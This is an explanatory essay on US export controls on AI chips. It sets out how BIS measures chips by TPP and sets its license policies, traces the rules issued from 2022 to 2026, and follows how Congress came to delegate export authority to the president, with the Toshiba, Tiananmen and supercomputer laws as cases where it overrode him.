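# Congress and AI chip export controls: why the executive branch usually decides, and what shapes the bills that would change that

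## How the United States controls exports of AI chips

Export controls on AI chips are United States government rules on selling abroad the processors that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Some rules forbid a sale outright, but most require the seller to get a government license first. They mainly affect China, and since October 2022 they have determined which products Chinese companies may buy from Nvidia, the largest designer of such chips, and its American rival AMD. An advanced AI chip is a dual-use item, meaning it has both civilian uses, such as ranking the goods in an online shop, and military uses, such as helping to design a missile.

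The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations, including exports, but forbids it to tax exports. This is why American restrictions have taken the form of bans and quantity limits, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a report from the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress. According to the report, Congress has delegated part of its power over exports to the executive branch through several statutes. The main one for dual-use goods is now the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Under ECRA, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules on chips and issues the licenses.

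### Lists, licenses and license policy

BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, a catalog of sensitive goods, software and technology. Its ten categories run from nuclear materials to aerospace, with electronics in category 3 and computers in category 4. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, which defines them by performance rather than by product name, so a company can work out from a data sheet whether a new design is covered.

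Whether an item on the list needs an export license depends on where it is going, so an entry may require a license for China but not for Canada. China is in Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo. For AI chips, the requirement also depends on where the buyer is headquartered. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a license to supply any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement therefore covers a Chinese firm's data center in Malaysia.

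The license policy sets the standard for deciding an exporter's application. Under a presumption of denial, the government refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason for an exception. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application with no fixed starting point, and under a presumption of approval, they normally approve it. Commerce shares the review with the departments of Defense, State and Energy. News reports often confuse the license requirement with the license policy, but BIS can open or close a market by changing the policy alone, as it did for China in January 2026.

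Exports to companies on the Entity List need a license, and for many of those companies the policy is a presumption of denial. BIS first published the list in 1997 to warn exporters about organizations that were diverting goods to weapons of mass destruction programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* (2021). The list has since grown to include Chinese companies such as the telecommunications firm Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

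### How the rules measure a chip

To describe AI chips by performance, BIS needed a number for computing power. It uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Data sheets already count both, so their readers can multiply the advertised operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers. The rules use the speed for "dense" calculations. They disregard the figure, twice as high, that Nvidia also advertises for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

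With 8-bit numbers the sums are short:

- H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market: 296 × 8 = 2,368
- H200, an older top-end chip: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- B200, from the newer Blackwell generation: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000

Multiplying by the bit length means a chip doesn't get a higher TPP just because it uses shorter numbers. The H200, for example, runs 16-bit operations at half the speed of 8-bit ones, so its TPP is the same for both.

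Since October 2023, the strictest part of entry 3A090 has covered data-center chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A lower tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimeters and a density of about 2.9. It misses the lower tier by 32 points of TPP on the first test and by 0.3 of density on the second, almost certainly by design.

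TPP measures only part of a chip's performance. When a chip runs a large language model rather than training one, its speed is often limited by how fast it can fetch data from memory, and the H20 is close to the H200 in this respect. To qualify for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule, a chip must therefore have both a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second.

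| Chip | 8-bit operations (trillion per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Within the January 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The TPP limit sits just above AMD's MI325X and well below Nvidia's B200.

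### The executive decisions, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on October 7, 2022, covering advanced chips, supercomputers and the machines that make chips. Exporting a chip to China then required a license if the chip reached 4,800 on the rule's measure of computing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia kept its chips' computing power but slowed their connections, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended the 2022 rule to close that gap. It replaced the connection test with a test of performance density, meaning computing power relative to chip area, and Nvidia responded by introducing the H20.

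In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In April, it had told Nvidia by letter that exporting the H20 chip to China now required a license, which halted sales without any published rule. Three months after the letter, it reversed itself and assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

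The H200 is a much larger step, with nearly seven times the H20's TPP. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China, and AMD the MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. BIS put the decision into regulatory form five weeks later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips within the two performance limits moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. They still need a license, and the exporter has to meet a long list of conditions:

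- The sale must not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- Total exports of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped of that model to users in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who rent the chips remotely, and the chips may not go to military users.
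- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment.

The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States. Shipments to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, so an H200 made in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer has to pass through the United States to qualify.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the change in a BIS statement, saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argued that controls that once set clear limits had become conditional and "administratively dense", harder to explain and easier to contest. Most of the chip bills stem from a disagreement over aims that Rostoum also described, in which the White House assumes it can only shape China's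 technological rise and Congress still treats denial as feasible.

The United States has licensed far more AI chips for sale to China than companies have delivered. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). This was partly because the Chinese government issues its own import licenses case by case. A limited number of H200s arrived under those licenses in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The fullest figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). By November 19, 2026, companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000.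 Some of the approvals were for Alibaba and Tencent, which are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. That list is separate from the export rules' definition of a military user, so a company on it can still receive a license.

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent time on one in another country, and the newest rule tightens controls on this practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, requires exporters to get a license for chips that they know will go to a data center supplying a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000. That is 758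 H200s or 334 B200s, a small installation by industry standards. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. In addition, it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

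As of December 2026, BIS reviews license applications case by case for exports to China of chips up to the level of the H200 and MI325X. It presumes denial for the B200 and other chips above the limits. Large-scale chip rental to Chinese companies abroad also requires a license.

None of these decisions needed a vote in Congress. Most did not need the public notice required for ordinary regulations either, because ECRA exempts export rules from it. BIS filed the January 2026 rule on a Tuesday afternoon, and it took effect that Thursday. BIS put the November rule into force first and is now taking public comments on it. The next head of the bureau could reverse either rule just as quickly.

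### What it means for Congress to direct the executive

Congress directs the executive branch when it passes a statute that requires or forbids a particular control. For example, a law could order BIS to refuse every license for chips above a stated TPP, or forbid it to require licenses for sales to a certain ally. One provision of a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). BIS was already refusing sales of the most powerful Blackwell chips, such as the B200, as a matter of policy. The bill would codify that refusal (write it into statute), so BIS could not drop it during those two years unless Congress changed the law.

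Other kinds of provision leave the decision with the executive branch. A grant of authority allows the president to control chips but does not require it. A "sense of Congress" clause states a preference and has no legal force. A right to information can embarrass officials, and lawmakers have used theirs twice over the H200. In December 2025 Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrats on the committees that oversee BIS, invoked their legal right to records of the decision, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025). BIS still issued its rule three weeks later. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under ECRA to publish the license figures, but publishing them does not cancel any license.

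A statute can impose mandatory duties without being directing in this sense. ECRA orders the Commerce Department to keep a control list. It also orders the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies and, at a minimum, to require a license to export them to countries under an arms embargo, including China. But the executive branch chooses which technologies qualify, and ECRA itself sets no threshold that an H200 or a B200 would exceed.

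## How Congress handed export controls to the president

Congress has written five general export control laws since 1940, and in each it let the executive branch choose which goods to control and which buyers to refuse. Until 2018, its one check on the president was that this authority expired every few years unless Congress renewed it. Whenever Congress missed the date, presidents used emergency powers to keep the same rules in force, which weakened that check.

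### The statutes from 1940 to 1979

Before the Second World War, the United States rarely restricted exports except in wartime. In July 1940 Congress authorized the president to control exports of military equipment and munitions. In 1942 it extended that authority to "any articles, technical data, materials or supplies", according to the 2021 report by Fergusson and colleagues. After the war, Congress announced a general policy of ending emergency controls, but it kept renewing the export authority for fixed periods because members feared that foreign demand for American goods would push up prices at home. Demand was a concern because the war had wrecked farms and factories across Europe and East Asia.

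The Export Control Act of 1949 made the power a regular part of peacetime government. The president could restrict exports to prevent shortages at home, further foreign policy or protect national security. Congress left the president to decide which goods to withhold from which countries. It also exempted the controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that makes agencies consult the public on new rules and lets people challenge agency decisions in court. The main limit was that the act was due to expire in 1951. The Korean War had begun by then, and Congress renewed the act seven times between 1951 and 1965, largely unchanged.

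By the late 1960s American companies were complaining that they lost sales to European and Japanese competitors, whose governments had looser rules. Congress replaced the 1949 act with the Export Administration Act of 1969, which moved away from a near-embargo on the Soviet bloc. The president could still control goods that buyers could get from other countries, but now had to report the reasons to Congress. Officials had to tell exporters why they had refused or delayed a license. In 1977 Congress barred the government from deciding controls on a country solely by whether it was communist. The government also had to weigh factors such as the country's relations with the United States and its ability to stop American goods from being passed on.

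The Export Administration Act of 1979, from which today's export regulations descend, contained more detailed limits. Controls that a president imposed for foreign policy reasons expired after a year unless the president extended them, and they could not cover medicine or donated food. A company could also argue that a control was pointless because the buyer could get a comparable product from a foreign supplier, a claim known as "foreign availability". Yet *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* (Fergusson, Shuey and colleagues, 2003) points out that the act's national security provisions did not prohibit any export, order the government to refuse any application or require a license for any product. The executive branch decided which goods to control and for which destinations.

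### How emergency powers replaced the expired acts

In the 1970s Congress began to miss deadlines for renewing export controls. Presidents Nixon and Ford kept them in force under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a 1917 law that Congress had widened in 1933 to cover any national emergency a president declared, even in peacetime. When the 1969 act lapsed in September 1976, Ford used this power, and Congress did not renew the act until the following June.

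By then many members thought that emergency government had gone too far. A Senate committee had found that the country had technically been in a state of emergency since March 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976 and, a year later, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). To use IEEPA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2019), the president has to declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, consult Congress where possible, report to it every six months and renew the declaration every year. A House committee wrote at the time that emergencies are "by their nature rare and brief". But a declaration gives the president wide power, including the power to regulate or prohibit the export of any property in which a foreign country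 or foreign national has an interest.

Presidents went on to use IEEPA six times to replace the lapsed export act. The notes to the U.S. Code list the orders:

| President | Date of order | What ended it or took its place |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan | October 14, 1983 | Reagan revoked it in December 1983 |
| Reagan | March 30, 1984 | Reagan revoked it in July 1985 |
| George H. W. Bush | September 30, 1990 | Clinton revoked it in September 1993, after Congress had extended the act |
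| Clinton | June 30, 1994 | Clinton replaced it in August 1994 |
| Clinton | August 19, 1994 | Congress revived the act in November 2000 |
| George W. Bush | August 17, 2001 | ECRA became the main authority in August 2018 |

The controls rested on emergency powers for about 27 of the 35 years between October 1983 and August 2018. The emergency arose because Congress failed to renew the 1979 act. In *Message to the Congress on the Continuation of the National Emergency*, Bush (1991) described the threat as one "caused by the lapse" of that act. To meet IEEPA's requirement of a foreign threat, the orders cited the unrestricted access that foreign buyers would otherwise have to American technology.

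Exporters noticed little difference. They applied to the same office under the same rules, and the Commerce Department reorganized all the export regulations in 1996 while the act was out of force. The lapse mainly hurt enforcement. Under IEEPA, a company that willfully broke the rules risked a fine of $50,000, compared with $1 million or five times the value of the goods under the 1979 act, according to the 2003 report by Fergusson and colleagues. Commerce's agents lost their police powers and had to be deputized as US marshals. IEEPA also had no clause protecting the confidentiality of license applications, and officials found it awkward to urge Russia and China to pass export control laws when the United States had no current one.

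Congress dealt with the worst of these problems by amending the emergency law, IEEPA. It raised the law's penalties in 2006 and again in 2007. The maximum civil fine became $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, and the maximum prison term became 20 years. The 1979 act had allowed civil fines of up to $100,000 and prison terms of up to 10 years. After 2007, weak penalties were no longer a strong argument for a new export act.

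An expiry date gives Congress leverage only if the president loses something when the law lapses. Without IEEPA, a lapse would have left most dual-use exports uncontrolled, and Congress would have had to pass something within days. IEEPA allowed licensing to continue even if members disagreed for years. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, conceded at a March 2018 hearing that the arrangement "has worked, more or less", but said it was not how the rule of law should operate, according to FreightWaves' *Lawmakers push bill to codify export control reform*. Congress could have voted to end any of these emergencies, but as of August 2019 it had never tried to end any emergency declared under IEEPA.

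### The bill that Bush vetoed in 1990

As the Cold War was ending in 1990, both Congress and President George H. W. Bush wanted looser controls on trade with Eastern Europe, but they disagreed about who should decide on them. In May the White House threatened to veto the House bill, H.R. 4653 (*Statement of Administration Policy*, American Presidency Project, 1990). It objected that the bill would reveal American negotiating proposals to CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their controls. It also opposed wider court review and a deadline for the president to decide when agencies disagreed. The White House asked instead for a simple one-year extension of the 1979 act.

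The House passed the bill six days later by 312 to 86, according to Voteview's *101st Congress > House > Vote 518* (1990). That was well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Congress then added mandatory sanctions on foreign companies that helped to spread chemical and biological weapons, and sent Bush the final version at the end of its session. Bush killed the bill on November 16 with a pocket veto, which Congress cannot override. In a pocket veto, a bill dies because the president leaves it unsigned for ten days and Congress has adjourned.

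In his memorandum, published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990), he accepted the bill's main goals but complained of the "rigid way" it imposed sanctions and its "micromanagement of export controls". He said he would pursue the goals under powers he already had. An executive order directed the same sanctions but left him flexibility in applying them. He also told agencies to drop most dual-use licenses for CoCom members by June 1991 and to speed up other reviews.

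The 1979 act had lapsed on September 30, and Bush had declared his emergency the same day. By the time of the veto, the controls had run for six weeks without the act. Bush could reject a bill to reauthorize it and still have every power he needed to run the controls.

### The bill that died in the House in 2001 and 2002

Congress tried again several times in the next decade. In 1996 the House passed a rewrite, but the Senate Banking Committee only held a hearing on it. In 1999 the committee approved its own bill 20 to 0. The chairmen of four other Senate committees (Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Governmental Affairs and Intelligence) then placed holds on it, according to Fergusson (2003), in *The Export Administration Act*, which meant they gave notice that they would object to bringing it to the floor. The bill never reached the floor.

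Senator Mike Enzi, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a similar bill, S. 149, in January 2001. It would have freed mass-market products and products also available from foreign suppliers from most national security controls, and sharply raised the penalties for violations. Supporters described this as building a higher wall around fewer things. The computer, software, telecommunications, satellite, machine tool and aerospace industries lobbied for new legislation, and they wanted the two exemptions most. Opponents of the exemptions, mostly national security specialists, argued that almost any product could qualify as mass-market. Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, said that the business community had written the bill to maximize sales to China (Odessey, 2001, *Early Vote Indicates Support for Export-Control Reform Bill*).

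The new president, George W. Bush, supported the bill after the Banking Committee adopted some 21 changes that his administration had asked for. In April the majority leader tried to bring it to the floor, but Richard Shelby, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, objected. Phil Gramm, the Banking Committee's chairman, replied by listing the security laws under his committee's jurisdiction. "Quite frankly, I believe some of this dispute is about jurisdiction," he said, according to the Congressional Record (2001). He also called the long lapse of the export act "a terrible indictment of the Congress".

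In the summer of 2001 the Democrats took control of the Senate, and the bill's Republican opponents lost their chairmanships. The Senate passed the bill on September 6 by 85 to 14. The House received it and held it at the desk on September 10, the last action listed in the *Bill Summary & Status for the 107th Congress*.

The attacks of September 11 came the next day, but the House had already begun moving toward a stricter bill. On August 1, its International Relations Committee had approved a companion bill, H.R. 2581, with 35 amendments, many of which tightened it. The bill then went to six other committees: Agriculture, Armed Services, Energy and Commerce, Intelligence, Judiciary, and Ways and Means.

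The House Armed Services Committee's version of the bill, described in its *Export Administration Act of 2001* (2002), would have moved much of the power from Commerce to the Pentagon. The defense secretary would have kept a list of militarily critical technologies, such as stealth, and could have vetoed any license for an item on it unless the president overruled him. Any other license would have been denied if the reviewing agencies could not agree, unless one of them appealed. Commerce would have had to give Congress 30 days' notice before changing the export status of most items on the national security list. The committee approved this version 44 to 6 in March 2002.

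The Bush administration strongly opposed both House committees' amendments, and the full House never voted on the bill. Large majorities in Congress had backed two incompatible versions. The president supported the Senate's version, but the House committees would not accept it without changes he opposed. A member reintroduced a rewrite in January 2003, but it did not advance. No one attempted a comprehensive bill in 2007 or 2008, according to *The Export Administration Act* (Fergusson 2009).

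Supporters of reform had tried to use the expiry date to push it through. In July 2001 the House passed a bill that would have extended the 1979 act until November. According to Stone's *Export Administration Measure Extended*, Enzi opposed short-term renewals because he thought the act needed an overhaul first. The act expired on August 20. Bush had signed the emergency order three days earlier, and it lasted 17 years.

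### What ECRA gave the president in 2018

Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Eliot Engel, its senior Democrat, introduced the bill that became ECRA in February 2018. They said it would restore the controls' statutory basis and give Congress more oversight. It became law that August as part of the annual defense bill and repealed most of the 1979 act.

ECRA directs the president to control the export of dual-use items and their re-export from one foreign country to another. The commerce secretary must maintain the control list and a list of dangerous foreign buyers, require licenses, and monitor shipments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*. Individuals who willfully break the rules face fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Even with the new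 mandate on emerging technologies, the president and the agencies have nearly as much freedom to decide what goes on the lists as they had under the earlier acts.

ECRA keeps the old exemption from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. BIS therefore does not have to consult the public on new rules, and a company cannot use that act to ask a court to set aside a license refusal as arbitrary. The company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond anything the statute allows, but those claims are much harder to win. A company facing a fine has more protection, because BIS must offer it a hearing first.

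The largest change was that ECRA has no expiry date. Ordinary dual-use controls no longer depended on declared emergencies, and BIS agents and exporters had a firmer legal basis. But Congress lost a regular chance to attach new limits when the law came up for renewal. In 1977, for example, it changed the treatment of communist countries in the same law that revived the lapsed act. Since 2018, a member who wants to limit the president's discretion has had to start a new bill or attach the limit to another one, and if Congress does nothing, the president's authority continues.

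### Why Congress kept delegating

Congress gave the president broad authority in every export control statute it passed, and between 1990 and 2018 it could not get a new one into law.

Rivalry between committees explains much of Congress's failure to legislate. In the Senate, the Banking Committee treated export controls as economic policy and approved bills almost unanimously, but the committees responsible for defense, intelligence and foreign policy held them up. In the House, each committee that amended the 2001 bill moved it further from the Senate's version. Tucker (2007), in *The Challenge of American Export Control Law-Making*, a master's thesis based mainly on Enzi's campaign, attributed the failure to a lack of empowered leadership and cleared industry of most of the blame. That explanation fits the House, where nobody brought the committees together, better than the Senate, which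 did pass the bill. Rivalry cannot account for the breadth of the statutes, because Congress delegated just as freely in 1949 and 1979, when it did manage to legislate, and in 2018 it agreed to make the delegation permanent.

The best-supported explanation for the long gap is the combination of the veto and IEEPA. A president who disliked a bill could veto it and keep running the controls under IEEPA, as Bush did in 1990. Committee rivalry lasted as long as it did partly because it had so few consequences.

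Commerce was deciding more than 10,000 license applications a year around 2001, so speed is a good reason to let an agency handle them, but it hardly justifies 17 years of emergency rule. The pace of technology is a better argument for leaving controls to the executive branch. In the 2001 debate, Gramm attacked a computing limit that Congress had written into law in the 1990s. He said that computer performance was doubling every six months and that companies had to lobby the president to keep the limit up to date. A statutory limit on AI chips would have the same problem, though Congress could include a procedure for updating it.

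The executive branch knows more than Congress about foreign buyers and their military connections, but this secret information explains less than one might expect about why Congress delegates. Members of the armed services and intelligence committees, who see more classified material than most of their colleagues, were among the strongest advocates of tighter statutes in 1999 and 2001. If ignorance were the reason for delegating, they should have been the most willing to leave matters to the president.

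Courts have mostly not interfered, partly because Congress told them not to. Cases from the lapses, when the controls rested on emergency powers alone, are more revealing. In *United States v. Spawr Optical Research* (1982), a federal appeals court upheld convictions for shipping laser mirrors to the Soviet Union without a license during the lapse of 1976 and 1977. The court declined to second-guess the president's claim of an emergency. A ruling the other way might have forced Congress to legislate, so judicial deference helped keep the arrangement going.

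Delegation also spares members the blame when a sale goes wrong or a factory loses an order. In recorded votes, members backed general frameworks by 312 to 86 in 1990 and 85 to 14 in 2001. Those frameworks mostly left officials to approve or refuse particular sales, so members did not have to vote on them. This record fits a wish to avoid blame, but members who simply thought officials were better at licensing would have voted the same way.

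Industry spokesmen complained about delays in case-by-case licensing and the lack of court review, and they lobbied for a law that would take whole classes of products off the list. But once the House committees added new restrictions, business joined the administration in opposing them. Exporters could at least tolerate executive discretion. Commerce refused only 225 of 10,771 applications, according to figures from its 2001 annual report that Fergusson cites. It approved 82 percent and returned the rest, often because the exporter had not needed a license.

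Some scholars doubt that executive dominance is the right description. They argue that presidents often use emergency powers to do quickly what Congress wants, either because a statute tells them to or because members have made their wishes clear. Considerable evidence supports this. During the lapses, presidents kept the expired act's rules in force, though they could have written new ones, and Bush carried out much of the 1990 bill by order. Many members also preferred to give the president discretion. Three Democrats on the House Armed Services Committee voted against its 2002 version partly because it would "tie the President's hands".

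The view explains less well the cases where Congress wanted to bind the president, as it did with the mandatory sanctions of 1990. Bush adopted the sanctions but kept the right to decide how to apply them. The majority on the Armed Services Committee also did not trust agencies to follow its wishes. It justified the 30-day notice rule by citing the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, which had described a longstanding failure by the executive branch to run export controls as Congress intended.

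## When Congress did override the president on exports

Between 1988 and 1998 Congress passed four laws that restricted particular exports or exporters against the president's wishes. Two imposed sanctions, one on the Japanese company Toshiba and one on China, but allowed the president exceptions or waivers. Another set a speed limit for computers that presidents could raise, and they raised it from 2,000 to 190,000 units in just over four years. The last put commercial satellites on the munitions list, gave the president no way to remove them, and remained in force for 14 years.

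### Sanctions over Toshiba and Tiananmen

In 1987 Americans learned that two companies from allied countries had helped the Soviet navy make its submarines quieter. Toshiba Machine, a Toshiba subsidiary, had sold a Leningrad shipyard milling machines that could cut smoother propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, had supplied the computer controls. Both sales broke the rules of CoCom, the allies' export control committee. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023) describes CoCom as an informal organization that worked largely out of public view. CoCom left each member to punish its own companies. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to shut the whole Toshiba group out of the American market.

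The Reagan administration wanted to leave the punishment to Japan and Norway, and American manufacturers that bought Toshiba's parts lobbied against a general ban. The final sanctions, part of the August 1988 trade act, were much narrower. They barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years. The parent companies lost only their US government contracts, so Toshiba went on selling laptops and televisions to American consumers. The contract ban also had exceptions for defense needs and spare parts, which achieved most of what a waiver would have.

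The same act required the president to impose two to five years of sanctions for later breaches of CoCom controls, but only after determining that the breach substantially strengthened the Soviet bloc in a critical technology. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title lists exceptions for existing defense contracts, sole suppliers and joint weapons production.

In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales within a day but opposed sanctions written into law, which he thought would limit his options. The House voted for them unanimously. Congress attached the sanctions to a State Department authorization bill. Bush vetoed the bill in November 1989 over an unrelated provision, then signed a second version in February 1990. The law suspended exports of munitions, police equipment and satellites for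 launch on Chinese rockets. It also stopped the U.S. government from easing other export controls on China.

Bush could lift any of these measures by reporting to Congress either that China had made progress on political reform or that lifting it was in the national interest. He and President Clinton cited the national interest for satellites, issuing about a dozen waivers between them by 1998. The bans on arms and police equipment, which affected few American exporters, lasted for decades.

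### The supercomputer limit of 1997

The computing limit that Senator Gramm attacked in the 2001 debate came from the defense bill for fiscal 1998. It was set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The Commerce Department had been raising its own MTOPS limits for years. It required a license to export computers above 195 MTOPS in 1992 and above 1,500 in 1994.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration loosened the system further and sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 contained about 50 countries that worried American officials but were not outright enemies, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Sales to military buyers in these countries required a license above 2,000 MTOPS, while sales to civilian buyers required one only above 7,000. For computers between those two limits, the seller had to determine whether the buyer was military or civilian.

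Sellers sometimes failed to keep computers from reaching foreign weapons and military research sites. Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the license rules and installed them at Arzamas-16, where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. In 1997 American officials traced a Sun Microsystems machine to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. It had come through a Hong Kong distributor without a license, according to the Congressional Research Service report *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

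Clinton twice threatened to veto the response that Congress wrote into the defense bill, then signed the bill on November 18, 1997. The law changed four things:

- Anyone planning to ship a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country had to notify Commerce first. Commerce passed the notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments and the arms control agency. If any of the five objected in writing within ten days, the seller needed a license.
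- The president could raise the limit, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report. The report had to cover whether foreign suppliers offered comparable machines, all their potential military uses, and the effect on national security.
- The president could take a country out of Tier 3 after 120 days' notice. The law did not allow this for nuclear powers outside NATO, meaning China and Russia, or for certain countries that had not signed the nuclear nonproliferation treaty.
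- Commerce had to verify every such computer after delivery.

William Reinsch, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, called the requirements "unrealistic both philosophically and procedurally", according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997). He predicted that they would waste inspectors' time and help foreign computer makers. But the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* pointed out that, by his own estimate, companies were exporting only about two affected computers a week.

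American companies exported 390 computers that needed verification in fiscal 1998. Commerce completed checks on 104 of them, or 27 percent, according to the General Accounting Office's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. Those checks found no problems, but another still under way had found two computers that might have gone to a military user. By January 2002, the backlog of checks had reached about 700.

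At first there was a reasonable case for the 2,000 limit. The Stanford University study behind the 1996 loosening had claimed that comparable machines were easy to get. The General Accounting Office (GAO) tested that claim, and its *Export Controls* (1998) concluded that Tier 3 countries could not buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restriction. American manufacturers also reported no sales lost to foreign competitors there. The advance notices also helped officials catch some doubtful sales. A supporter of the law said at a 1999 U.S. House of Representatives hearing that officials had turned more than 10 percent of the notices into full license applications.

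### How ordinary computers overtook the limit

The president first used the power to raise the limit in July 1999, 20 months after the law passed. These are the main increases since then:

| Announced or reported to Congress | Limit for Tier 3 countries |
|---|---|
| November 1997 (the statute) | 2,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 12,500 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
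| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) |
| June 2016 | 12.5 weighted teraflops |
| January 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops |

The 180-day wait was too slow for the market. On February 1, 2000, as the increase to 6,500 took effect, the Clinton administration announced the next one, to 12,500. That increase took effect on August 14, and on August 30 the administration announced another, to 28,000. In October Congress used another defense bill to cut the wait to 60 days.

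The government raised the limit as mass-market processors got faster. Officials reportedly chose the 2002 limit with Intel's new Itanium chip in mind. One Itanium reached 6,500 MTOPS, more than three times the original limit of 2,000, and a common server with 32 of them reached about 190,000. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. If the original limit had stayed in place, the government would have been reviewing sales of office PCs to India.

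However, a computer was just as useful to a foreign weapons designer after it became common. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. Officials raised the limit because they could no longer keep such machines from anyone.

Buyers could also get around the limit by linking small computers into a cluster. In December 2000 the license limit was 28,000 MTOPS, but people had already built clusters of about 70,000 from parts anyone could buy. A research center in India, which was under American export restrictions, advertised one. The General Accounting Office (GAO, 2000) judged from this evidence, in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*, that controlling individual machines did not work. Officials at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were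 easier to build than to run, because operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. This extra work slowed a foreign weapons program but did not stop it.

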